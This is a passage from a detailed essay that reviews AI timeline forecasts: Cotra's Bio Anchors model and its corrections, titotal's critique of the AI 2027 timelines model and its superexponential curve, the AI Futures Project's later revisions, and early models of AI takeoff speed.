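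Together, these inputs predicted the growth of compute well up to 2025. If spending on the largest training run rises from about $1 million in 2019 to $1 billion in 2025, and compute prices fall at Cotra's rate, the compute used in that run grows about 4.2x a year. Estimates of the actual growth range from 3.6x to 5x. After 2025, she expected budgets to double only every two years, which would slow compute growth to 1.9x a year, and it is too early to say how wrong that was.

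### One study of image classifiers

For algorithmic progress, Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They took six leading image classifiers from 2012 to 2019, trained each until it matched the 2012 score of a network called AlexNet, and recorded how much computation that took. The 2019 network needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. The computation needed therefore halved every 16 months, which means efficiency grew by about 68% a year.

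Cotra then adjusted this downwards, both because of the worry about narrow benchmarks and because she thought a transformative system might need separate advances in vision, language and motor control. Her halving times of 2 to 3.5 years amount to efficiency gains of 22% to 41% a year, which Alexander rounds to 30%. Epoch later estimated 200% a year, so the same result needs a third as much computation as the year before. By 2025 the difference between 30% and 200% had compounded to a factor of about 65.

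On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment accounts for roughly a third of the gap, and the study accounts for the rest. Astral Codex Ten explains that later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varied tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching a 2012 score was a simple task, and researchers had already made most of the easy improvements on it, but they still had many left to find at the frontier.

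Cotra had reason to allow for much faster algorithmic progress, though not to expect it. Besides Hernandez and Brown's, the only systematic study she was aware of gave halving times of 13 to 36 months, and even a 13-month halving time means progress of only about 90% a year. But a reader of her 2022 update pointed out that Hernandez and Brown had also found faster progress for some transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, and for some systems that learn by trial and error.

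The 200% figure is also uncertain. Some critics say that Epoch's method credits algorithms with gains that came from making models larger, so Crox also tried a rate of 1.5x a year. He thought the training methods behind reasoning models might instead raise the rate from 3x a year to 10x or more, though he had no measurement of that. The rate is hard to estimate partly because algorithmic gains depend on scale. Transformers beat older designs at today's sizes but lose to them at small ones, and many minor tweaks help one family of models but not another. If computing power grows 3.6x a year, crossing twelve orders of magnitude takes 16 years if algorithms improve 1.5x a year and less than 8 if they improve 10x a year.

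### How fast the model expected effective compute to grow

Twelve orders of magnitude separate GPT-3 from 10³⁵ FLOP, the middle of Cotra's distribution for what transformative AI would need. If growth is constant, the division that persons A and B used gives the time needed to cross that gap. Alexander and Crox disagree about which growth factors to put into it:

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Where the figure comes from | Years to cross the gap | Date, starting in 2020 |
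|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | Expected, according to Crox | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6x | Expected, according to Alexander | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7x | Measured, according to Alexander | 12 | 2032 |
| 12x | Measured, according to Crox | 11 | 2031 |

The two measured figures differ because Alexander uses 3.6x for the growth of computing power and Crox uses 4x or slightly more. This changes the answer by about six months. The two expected figures are eight years apart, so which of them is right matters more.

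Crox's 2.5x a year matches the original settings of Davidson's model and Cotra's inputs after 2025, which multiply out to between 2.3x and 2.6x. Before 2025, her fast-rising budgets imply 5x to 6x a year. Alexander's 3.6x matches neither period, and he gives the same figure for the measured growth of computing power alone, so he may have confused the two rates. Over the whole period, 2.5x is the better summary, and it leads to 2050, which was Cotra's median.

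The growth rate will not stay constant. Crox expects the cost of data centres to slow growth around 2030, with computing power growing 2.5x a year and algorithms improving 2.25x a year by the early 2030s. But on the measured trend, developers would have covered more than ten of the twelve orders of magnitude by 2030, so slowing to Crox's rates then would add only about seven months to the time needed to cover all twelve.

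### Correcting one input at a time

Alexander writes that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current dates. Simple division supports him, since combining Cotra's 1.9x growth in computing power with 3.0x in algorithms gives 5.6x a year, which closes the gap in 16 years. But that calculation leaves out a cap in Cotra's actual model, which limits the total gain from algorithms to a hundredfold for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, a thousandfold for the genome and medium-horizon anchors, and more for the other two.

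The simplified copy of her model shows what those limits do:

| Algorithmic progress in the copy | Chance by 2031 | First year with at least a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates and limits | 12% | 2048 |
| Cotra's rates, no limits | 12% | 2046 |
| 3.0x a year, Cotra's limits | 19% | 2048 |
| 3.0x a year, no limits | 38% | 2034 |

Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress alone does not move the median. Algorithms reach the limits sooner and then stop improving, and by the 2040s even Cotra's slow rates have brought most of the anchors to their limits. Removing the limits alone moves the median by two years, while making both changes moves it by fourteen.

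So a reader who opened the spreadsheet in 2020 and changed one setting at a time could have concluded that neither setting mattered much. The limits were at least as poorly supported as the rate, and at 3.0x a year, algorithmic progress would have passed the lowest limit in 2024. But the 2034 date in the last row also depends on a guess that algorithms can cut the computation needed by nearly seven orders of magnitude from its 2020 level.

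Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, objected that Cotra had made the model overconfident by using single fixed values for core inputs such as algorithmic progress. He wanted distributions that change over time. Based on the copy, Cotra's probability for 2031 would have risen from 12% to 18%, with no change in her best guess, if she had kept her own settings as the most likely case and given the bottom row of the table a one-in-four chance. Alexander agrees with the objection, and thinks a formal sensitivity analysis over such distributions might have shown how much depended on algorithmic progress. That analysis would also have had to vary the limits.

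Hobbhahn also put his own values into the model and got a median of about 2036. He was right that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra thought, although his rate of 54% to 70% a year was still far below Epoch's. He also assumed that a transformative system could run on about a third of the brain's computation, whereas Cotra had assumed ten times the brain's, and nothing since has shown which of them was closer. Only one of his changes, slower progress in hardware, pushed the date later, and he withdrew it in December 2023 because he had not allowed for the low-precision arithmetic that AI chips now use.

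### The 2025 re-run

Astral Codex Ten reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch's numbers. But Crox says he made two changes, and only one of them was to use Epoch's growth figures.

| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full economic automation |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Epoch's growth figures | Late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The figure of about 2030 is the mean of Crox's central, aggressive and conservative scenarios, which run from 2026 to 2035.

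Crox got the lower requirement by first estimating that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 100% takes about six orders of magnitude of effective compute. Crox then calculated from the size of the 2024 systems that full automation needs 2 × 10³² FLOP, where Davidson had assumed 10³⁶. Crox admits that the 2.5% is hard to ground in evidence and considers anything from 1% to 10% reasonable.

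The measured growth rates therefore bring the date forward by about six years, and the rest of the shift comes from Crox's judgment about the compute requirement. Critics of Bio Anchors had objected above all to guesses about how much compute AI needs. The re-run contains a new guess of this kind, but a better informed one, because Crox could look at actual AI systems instead of relying only on comparisons with brains, as Cotra had to.

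### What Cotra and her readers changed

In 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040 and put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 35%, up from 15%. She worked out what this implied about the evidence:

(0.35 ÷ 0.65) ÷ (0.15 ÷ 0.85) ≈ 3

What Ajeya Cotra had seen and thought since 2020 would have to be three times as likely if transformative AI comes by 2036 as if it does not.

Her main reason was that she had lowered the bar for what an AI system would need to do. She had pictured a system that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, including science. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most AI research, because AI could then speed up its own development and the other abilities would soon follow. A system that writes code gets quick feedback and may not need to learn new skills efficiently, so it could work with a smaller network and a shorter horizon. She also noted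 that deep learning had not stalled in the previous two years.

Her reasons did not include faster measured progress in algorithms, although she did expect growing investment to speed up research. In the comments, a reader asked whether she still assumed a halving every two and a half years, since newer data reportedly suggested one year. She had brought her date forward by a decade without correcting the input that Alexander later blamed. She had stated this assumption openly and warned about it herself, but she still had no particular reason to check it first.

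Cotra also acknowledged other, opposing pressures. A large revision would make her earlier view look less reasonable, which gave her an incentive to change her forecast too little. But most of the people around her expected AI soon, and she rarely heard anyone say that her dates were too early.

Her more recent forecasts concern nearer events. Early in 2026 she predicted that by the end of that year, METR's longest measured time horizon would reach 24 hours, and she gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research. Within weeks she published a correction, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

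Other people used Cotra's spreadsheet to get very different dates. Kokotajlo recalls that his own settings gave a median of about 2030. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* gives about 2090 using the superforecasters' inputs, because the small budgets they forecast delayed the date more than their faster algorithmic progress brought it forward. Anyone can trace the sixty-year difference to particular settings, but in 2020 the model didn't help people decide whose settings were better.

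One commenter asked Kokotajlo why not admit that the intuition comes first and the parameters follow, if the same model yields 2030 or 2050 depending on the user. Kokotajlo replied that he thought playing with the model had shifted his intuitions, though he agreed that intuition still played a central role. That seems a fair description of how an expert uses such a model. It also means that his judgment deserves as much credit for his 2030 estimate as Cotra's method does.

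### Forecasters who had no model

Yudkowsky said in 2021 that Cotra's dates were predictably too late, and on present evidence he was right. He gave no median, so his forecast can't be scored as precisely as hers. Under Cotra's model, the chance of transformative AI by 2031 was about 10%. If it does arrive by then, a rival who had said 40% would have done four times as well.

Yudkowsky also expected a change of method, and Alexander thinks he has been wrong about that so far. Yudkowsky argued that either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better before 2050. Alexander believes the first has happened. The only relevant break in the trend he counts since 2020 came around 2024, when developers began letting models compute for longer before they answered, and he does not consider it a new paradigm.

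The LessWrong reply to Alexander disagrees. It estimates that GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before, and says that computing for longer when answering made up much of the difference. If so, recent progress has depended less than earlier progress did on training compute, the quantity that Bio Anchors tracks. A commenter answered that computing for longer soon costs more than hiring people, and so can't replace many orders of magnitude of training compute. The exchange did not settle the empirical question of how much this extra computation has contributed.

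Cotra did worse than the most aggressive forecasters of her time and about as well as the typical expert who used no model. AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's programmers in mid-2028. The AI academics surveyed in 2023 had a median of 2047, and they had seen three more years of progress than Cotra had. Comparing her only with Yudkowsky would be misleading, since people now cite him because his view has held up well.

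### Whether a corrected model counts as a success

Alexander is encouraged that correcting two growth rates would have made the Bio Anchors forecast look prescient. But with enough adjustable inputs, someone can make almost any model match a date chosen afterwards. The correction to algorithmic progress is less open to this objection, because Epoch estimated the rate from the performance of existing models, whatever date it implied. The evidence is much weaker for removing the limits on algorithmic progress, or for lowering the compute requirement as Crox did. The corrected date also matches what forecasters believe as of 2026 rather than a known outcome, and many of them reached that view by extrapolating the same trends.

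The Bio Anchors estimate of how much compute transformative AI needs remains untested. The short-horizon anchor's median requirement was 10³¹ FLOP, and Crox put the leading systems of late 2024 at around 10²⁷, so developers had not yet built anything large enough to test it. Alexander considers this anchor ruled out, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people a few seconds and are plainly not transformative. But this confuses METR's time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take people, with Cotra's, which concerns feedback during training. Developers train language models largely on next-word prediction, which has a very short horizon in Cotra's sense, and some of these models now complete tasks that take people hours, which if anything favours the short horizon.

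## Whether outsiders could inspect the AI 2027 timelines model

By 2025 forecasters could extrapolate from measurements of what AI systems did instead of starting from the brain. The AI Futures Project took this approach in AI 2027, its month-by-month story of superintelligence arriving in 2027. It released the story in April 2025 with five research supplements and the code for its simulations. In the timelines supplement, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could do a company's programming as well as a staff 30 times as large, with every programmer as good as the company's best and 30 times as fast.

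Two months later the blogger titotal, a computational physicist who claims no expertise in AI, published a critique almost as long as the supplement. In his spare time, he had read the model's roughly 300 lines of code and checked them against the authors' description.

### A threshold and a curve

The simpler of the supplement's two models starts from METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, which the authors set at 15 minutes for early 2025. Each author then guessed how long the horizon would have to be for a system to count as a superhuman coder. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months, while Lifland chose 10 years to allow for the limitations of METR's tasks.

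The AI 2027 timelines model also depends on a choice about how the horizon grows. On the exponential curve, it doubles every 4.5 months. On the "superexponential" curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. AI 2027 gave each curve a probability of roughly 40%. It described the second curve in a sentence, without an equation, and titotal worked out the equation.

Call the first doubling time T0 and the reduction a. The second doubling takes T0(1 − a), the third T0(1 − a)², and so on. The time for n doublings is the sum of this series:

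t = T0 × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) ÷ a

Solving for n gives the number of doublings by time t:

n = ln(1 − at/T0) ÷ ln(1 − a)

The horizon is the starting value H0 doubled n times, so:

H(t) = H0 × (1 − at/T0)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − a))

When a is 0.1, the exponent is about −6.6. Because the exponent is negative, the horizon grows without limit as the bracket shrinks toward zero over time. The bracket reaches zero at t = T0/a, which is 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months. The horizon doubles infinitely many times in those 45 months, which is possible because infinitely many shrinking intervals can have a finite total, as a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on add up to one. When titotal entered a date in 2030, he got a complex number.

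H0 does not appear in T0/a, so the curve becomes infinite after 45 months whatever the starting horizon. This explains what a Reddit user had found by changing the starting horizon in the real simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, and the median was 2035. The table leaves out the model's other steps and counts 167 working hours to a month and 2,000 to a year.

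| Starting horizon | Threshold | Months on the exponential curve | Months on the superexponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 44.8 | 29.3 |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73.3 | 36.9 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 206.0 | 44.6 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234.4 | 44.8 |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's. This difference separates their dates by more than two years on the exponential curve, but by less than eight months on the superexponential one. Like persons A and B, the two forecasters could disagree a great deal about what AI still had to achieve and still give similar dates.

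The nanosecond test is slightly unfair because it keeps the first doubling at 4.5 months. Anyone who followed the same curve back from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds would find a doubling time of about 16 years there, and so would never pair 15 nanoseconds with 4.5 months. But the test does show that when the curve becomes infinite depends only on the current doubling time and the 10%, which the authors fixed in every run without explaining why they chose it. With 5% the curve becomes infinite after 90 months, and with 15% after 30.

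### Reasons for the curve

AI 2027's timelines forecast argued that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks. Each step is roughly six doublings, and 0.9⁶ is about a half, so making each doubling 10% easier than the last is consistent with this guess. But titotal doubted the guess because he thought an amateur could get through a week's job by following tutorials, whereas a year's job takes someone with years of experience, and AI systems have far fewer examples of long tasks to learn from. Fithian later reanalyzed METR's tasks and also found that, of two tenfold increases in task length, the one to longer tasks was harder, though only for tasks of up to five hours.

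Another of their arguments was that AI companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. As titotal pointed out, this would make recent progress look faster than it was, which is a reason to expect slower growth. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

Even the "exponential" curve in the final forecast was not exponential, because AI 2027 assumed that AI speeds up AI research and applied this to every curve, bending them all upwards. titotal ran the assumption backwards in time and found it implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate in the supplement was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%.

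### A fit that the simulation did not use

Lifland and Jurkovic preferred their other model, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts with a forecast of when AI will match the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks from METR. The time horizon then grows to a lower threshold, and the model adds a series of delays for abilities RE-Bench doesn't test, such as handling large, complicated software projects.

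The supplement fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores, which put the first date between early 2026 and early 2027. But titotal did not find this curve in the simulation's code, which drew its dates from ranges that each forecaster had entered by hand. Lifland's 80% range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026.

He first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word and apologised after finding the ranges in a table he had missed. He still thought that readers who saw a curve drawn through data would assume the simulation used that curve. Lifland agreed that the text should have made this clearer, but he defended the practice, saying that forecasters should adjust a fit when they know something that isn't in the data. That seems right. Titotal's own unconstrained fit levelled off at about 0.5, although people had already written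 solutions that score 1.0. But if forecasters adjust the curve in this way, it supports the forecast much less than a reader would suppose.

A worse problem was that the curve in a graph on the AI 2027 website did not come from the model. Lifland confirmed this, and confirmed that the curve was only meant to give a rough sense of the model. It showed time horizons rising steeply towards a superhuman coder in early 2027, and members of the team later plotted new AI systems on versions of the graph and said the systems fitted the prediction. According to the caption, each doubling took 15% less time than the last, but the model used 10%. The most recent data point was twice as high as it should have been, and the two earliest were missing. After the critique, Lifland plotted simulated runs that did reach a superhuman coder in March 2027, and conceded that the published curve did not represent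 them.

### Two curves through eleven points

METR's data then covered 11 AI systems, and titotal fitted two accelerating curves to it, the superexponential curve and one of his own. Each had three adjustable parameters, and he could see almost no difference in how well they matched the past. By 2030, the superexponential curve gives an infinite horizon, while his gives a horizon of a few months.

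He then drew six curves, each with a plausible explanation for any data it didn't fit. Progress levels off in one of them and a superhuman coder never arrives, while in the others it arrives somewhere between mid-2026 and 2035. He endorsed none of the curves. The full model had at least nine parameters, and he argued that eleven observations were too few to determine which of a modeller's possible explanations was right.

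One commenter concluded that forecasters who choose a sensitive function and then pick the parameters that feel right "might as well draw the graph by hand". The commenter gave some weight to the authors' intuitions because the authors had a good record, but wanted readers to know that the forecast relied on intuition. Lifland mostly agreed, though he thought METR's data gave the model more support than the commenter suggested.

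The commenter preferred METR's simple exponential trend, which nobody had adjusted to suit a forecast. Another participant replied that the METR trend also needs many assumptions to yield a date for automated AI research, and that a different set of tasks, such as writing or graphic design, would give a very different curve.

### The $500 reply

Lifland replied for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, including the misleading graph and an inconsistency between the RE-Bench dates and the growth of time horizons, but they did not accept his conclusion. They still thought a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility, and said that even someone who ruled out built-in superexponential growth but accepted the rest of the model should give it a probability of more than 10%.

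They mainly disagreed about whether to include things nobody has measured. According to titotal, a complicated model needs evidence for each complication, whereas Lifland thought leaving out an important factor was also a guess, and usually a worse one. Lifland also argued that the case for superexponential growth is stronger at long horizons, since going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one day to ten. His revised model, already online by then, therefore let the acceleration start late in many runs. This is a reasonable argument that growth becomes superexponential at some point, but it does not show that this happens before a superhuman coder arrives, or that 10% is the right amount of acceleration.

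The reply first said the critique would not significantly move the authors' overall median, but Lifland later edited it to say that the resulting changes plausibly would. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) records that in July 2025 he moved his median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) from 2031 to 2033, citing corrections to the model and a METR study in which AI tools slowed programmers down.

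None of the private reviewers had raised titotal's objections. The story had dozens of drafts and a great many reviewers, but almost none of the reviewers looked at the timelines supplement. The team asked a few forecasters to review the supplement, mainly by estimating its parameters, but did not specifically ask about the model's structure. One group, FutureSearch, got a median of 2032, while the team had 2027 or 2028. One team member estimated that the timelines model had taken about 5% as much work as the story.

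An outsider could not have learned from the code why the story was set in 2027. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had been 2027 since December 2022, more than a year before the first draft. He says this median set the date, and that the team built the models alongside the story and used the timelines model largely as a check. If it had made 2027 look implausible, he says, they would have rewritten the story. In February 2025 he moved his median to 2028 and credited mainly the benchmarks-and-gaps argument, but added that he probably found it convincing because recent events had already shaped his intuitions. Someone who refuted the whole model would therefore have removed one reason for the date without addressing his earlier ones.

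### Acting on a flawed forecast

Titotal was most bothered that people were making life decisions because of AI 2027. He advised them to look for plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty about AI, and to avoid any that would fail badly if the forecast were wrong.

A writer who works on AI governance praised the critique and accepted its technical points. He had experimented with the code and set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero. But he replied that inaction is also a bet. The people he found reacting to AI 2027 had mostly made modest changes, such as saving less or delaying children by a few years. He doubted that any plan in AI governance would work for every timeline. He argued that someone who expects AGI within a few years should try to influence the current government, while someone who expects it in 30 years should spend a decade building expertise, and that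 anyone who tried to do both would do both badly.

He was right that everyone has to bet, but that doesn't mean this model improves the bet. Most of titotal's six curves reach a superhuman coder within about ten years, so a person who takes all of them seriously already has reason to prepare. The superexponential curve would justify preparing for 2027 in particular, but only with separate evidence for that curve.

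### Five years in one revision

The group replaced the model in December 2025. With every parameter at its median, the old time-horizon model had given a superhuman coder in January 2027 on the superexponential curve and in September 2028 on the exponential one. The new model gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke down the five-year difference from the earlier of those dates:

| Change to the model | Effect on the date |
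|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the growth of time horizons | About 1 year later |
| Less help from AI in research before the superhuman coder arrives | About 2 years later |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year later |
| Allowing for the computing power that experiments use | About 1 year later |

The two-year item came partly from an assumption the authors made without noticing. In the old model, software research never got harder, so if AI doubled the research effort and kept it doubled, progress would stay twice as fast forever. In practice, research gets harder as the easier ideas run out. The old model also overstated how much AI would help on the way to a superhuman coder. The authors traced half of that error to a bug and half to an optimistic choice of formula.

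This was the part of the model that titotal had tested by running it backwards. In June, Lifland had written that the team hadn't had time to look closely at that objection and probably wouldn't, and that the speed-up seemed intuitively reasonable. The test had drawn attention to the faulty equation six months before the authors corrected it, though it had not revealed either error.

The new model kept the disputed curve but let readers change it. Kokotajlo reported that switching his own version to pure exponential growth delayed the full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. If he also assumed that horizons would keep doubling about every four months, as they had recently, the date became 2030. Changing the curve's shape alone could still move his forecast as far as all the December changes combined had moved the model.

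### New anchors in 2026

By April 2026 both men had moved their forecasts earlier again. According to AI Futures, Kokotajlo's median for the "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers. This time they were responding mainly to evidence that METR's time horizons had kept growing quickly and that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had reached annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

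In August the AI Futures Project conceded that its use of time horizons had "huge weaknesses". Nobody could say what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagreed strongly about how superexponential the trend should be. These were two of titotal's main objections. AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview with Lifland the same month, included a segment on when time horizons go infinite.

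The group kept time horizons as one method and added two others. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the forecasters prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate:

months to automated coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

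Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or 21 months, which leads to the spring of 2028. The formula is short enough for an outsider to test by hand:

| Estimates | Months from August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 |
| Required uplift of 32, as in the full model | 25 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 15 |
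| Current uplift of 4, from a survey of Anthropic's staff | 13 |
| Current uplift of 1.04, Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound | 44 |

The threshold now makes a difference of months, and the most important input is a fact about the present that somebody could measure, though the existing measurements are poor. The 1.04 is the low end of the range in a METR study, which found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought this estimate was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The 4 is an average of self-reports by Anthropic's employees. The trend in those reports is even less reliable, since the earlier survey covered only 30 people, chosen because they used Claude Code the most.

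All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be slightly more confident. But the agreement is weak support for the dates, because the same people chose the parameters for each method and fed them into the same model of how computing power and research would grow. They admitted that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland had seen what the simple uplift model gave before he set his own uplift parameters.

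The forecast timelines shortened only slightly in August. By November, when METR estimated a speed-up that was very unlikely so soon under the model, the group expected AI to take over AI research during 2027.

### Grading the story

The authors also compared AI 2027 itself with what happened. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put progress on the story's quantitative measures at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. The August figure was 70% to 90%. At 75% of the predicted pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and Kokotajlo moved his median one month earlier to account for this.

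Part of the rise may come from how the AI Futures Project graded its predictions. Between the two assessments, it dropped some older predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025, and split one measure in two. It also found that progress on research uplift was far behind schedule, largely because its starting estimate had been wrong. The project explained that METR's study, which found that AI tools slowed programmers down, had not come out when it wrote the story, and that by late 2025 uplift had only reached about the level it had assumed for early that year.

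Some of the scenario's misses can't be measured as progress that was faster or slower than predicted. In the scenario, China's government has centralized its AI projects and prioritized acquiring computing power by mid-2026, but the AI Futures Project saw no sign of this. The leading American company is also secure against major criminal hackers and disgruntled employees by then, a standard the group doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI had reached.

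A pace of 75% is also hard to extrapolate because the grades so far cover only the part of the story before AI takes over coding, after which the story speeds up sharply. Real progress could match the early months fairly well and never speed up as the story does, or speed up later for reasons the story leaves out.

### Corrections or changes of mood

The forecasters' median dates for AGI, meaning AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. A sceptic might suspect that the forecasters follow their mood and adjust the model to match. Readers can partly check this for Lifland, because the AI Futures Project published the reasons he could remember for each change.

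| Date of forecast | Lifland's median for AGI | His reasons |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 2050 | AI did much better than he expected on two benchmarks |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Does not remember exactly, probably faster progress than expected |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Does not remember, partly time spent with people who expected AGI sooner |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early versions of the timelines model, high RE-Bench scores |
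| April 2025 | 2031 | Results of the two published models |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, METR's study of programmers |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Interim results from the new model |

He moved his forecast by 15 years between July 2022 and the middle of 2024, and can no longer say exactly why. The later changes are smaller, and an outsider can trace most of them to a result or a correction. The model made changes in his forecast easier to examine, though it didn't prevent them. It also introduced mistakes. He moved his forecast to 2031 partly because of a model that contained a bug and an assumption nobody had noticed, although he had already discounted its dates to allow for errors of that kind.

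The swings are also small compared with the uncertainty he stated. In December 2025 his 80% range for the automated coder ran from mid-2027 to 2085, so a two-year shift in his median over four months does not contradict his earlier forecast.

The direction of the December corrections is more troubling, because all four pushed the date later. This is only weak evidence that the original choices leaned towards early dates, since four corrections that were each equally likely to go either way would all go the same way about one time in eight. The pattern could also arise if Lifland, who already thought the old model's dates were too early, had looked hardest for mistakes that made them too early.

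None of the corrections has established whether time horizons are growing exponentially or along a curve that would reach infinity in finite time. More data could eventually distinguish the two, but tests get much more expensive as the tasks get longer. In December 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR would have more or less given up measuring time horizons by 2027, before anyone could tell which curve was right.

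## How parameters changed the debate over AI takeoff

The debate over takeoff is partly about whether real progress would speed up as it does in the AI 2027 story. Researchers had argued about takeoff for fifteen years, mostly in words, before Tom Davidson published a detailed model in 2023.

### Arguing about "slow" and "fast"

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated AI takeoff on a blog. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve its own design might go from unimpressive to overwhelmingly powerful within weeks or even hours, inside a single project. Hanson expected many firms to make small advances and trade them, so that no project could leave the rest of the world behind. But he also thought the world economy might one day double in months or even weeks, which most people would call fast. They disagreed as much about whether one project would pull far ahead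 as about speed, and they had no agreed way to measure speed.

In a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky called for research into the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligent an AI becomes when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. He argued that these returns would make growth accelerate, but as Open Philanthropy notes in its summary of Davidson's work, he did not try to make quantitative predictions. He also did not argue that takeoff would take weeks rather than years.

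A year later the philosopher Nick Bostrom put the problem as a ratio in his book *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

The equation sets the rate of progress equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the skilled effort going into improving the system, including the system's own effort, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If effort doubles, progress speeds up when the difficulty rises by half and slows down when it triples. Hanson and Yudkowsky could both have accepted this equation. Neither quantity had a unit, so nobody could use it to calculate a date.

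Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it lasted months or years. But he measured from human-level AI to superintelligence, which leaves out the years in which weaker systems might already be transforming the economy.

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined slow takeoff in a way that could be checked against economic statistics. World output must double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and an eight-year doubling must likewise come before a two-year doubling. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* instead uses the ratio between successive doubling times, calling ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. Doubling times of 24, 8, 2 and then 1 years would pass Christiano's test for slow takeoff, but the drop from 8 years to 2 would count as fast on Davidson's scale. By Davidson's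 calculation, no ratio in the past thousand years has been higher than 2.7.

Economic output can also be a late sign of AI progress. If regulation kept advanced AI out of most businesses, growth statistics might look ordinary until an AI was capable enough to seize power. Davidson therefore separated capabilities takeoff, the improvement in what AI can do, from impact takeoff, the growth in its effects on the world. He built his model mainly to forecast capabilities.

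### From 20% of tasks to 100%

Davidson measures takeoff from the point when AI could readily automate 20% of the cognitive tasks people do for pay to the point when it could readily automate all of them. He weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that automating the tasks would be profitable and that organisations could do it within a year if they gave it priority. There must also be enough chips to run the AI copies needed to replace the people involved.

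He admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as self-driving cars might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. At 20%, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, because wages make up about half of a $100 trillion economy.

The model extends Bio Anchors. Davidson keeps its assumption that some amount of compute would have been enough to train human-level AI with 2020 algorithms, and his best guess is 10³⁶ FLOP. He adds a second threshold, the effective compute needed to train an AI that can do 20% of tasks. He puts this at 10³² FLOP, so the gap is four orders of magnitude, though he thinks anything from one to eight is plausible.

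His evidence supports different estimates of the gap. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's. Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might take AI from 20% of tasks to 100%, which suggests a gap of about five orders of magnitude. Data on human brains suggest a smaller gap. People with brains 10% larger score about five IQ points higher on average. If that pattern held for a tenfold increase, an extrapolation Davidson calls heroic, it would add about 120 points. A network ten times larger might need a hundred times as much training compute, so the gap would be two orders of magnitude.

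Partly automating a job is awkward because its tasks depend on one another, so an AI that can take over a fifth of the work may be nearly able to take over all of it. But the gap could be more than five orders of magnitude if a fifth of tasks need only quick feedback in training and the hardest need feedback over months. He settled on four orders of magnitude by weighing these arguments, much as Cotra had settled on her weights.

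### Crossing the gap

Developers cross the gap by increasing the effective compute in the largest training run:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

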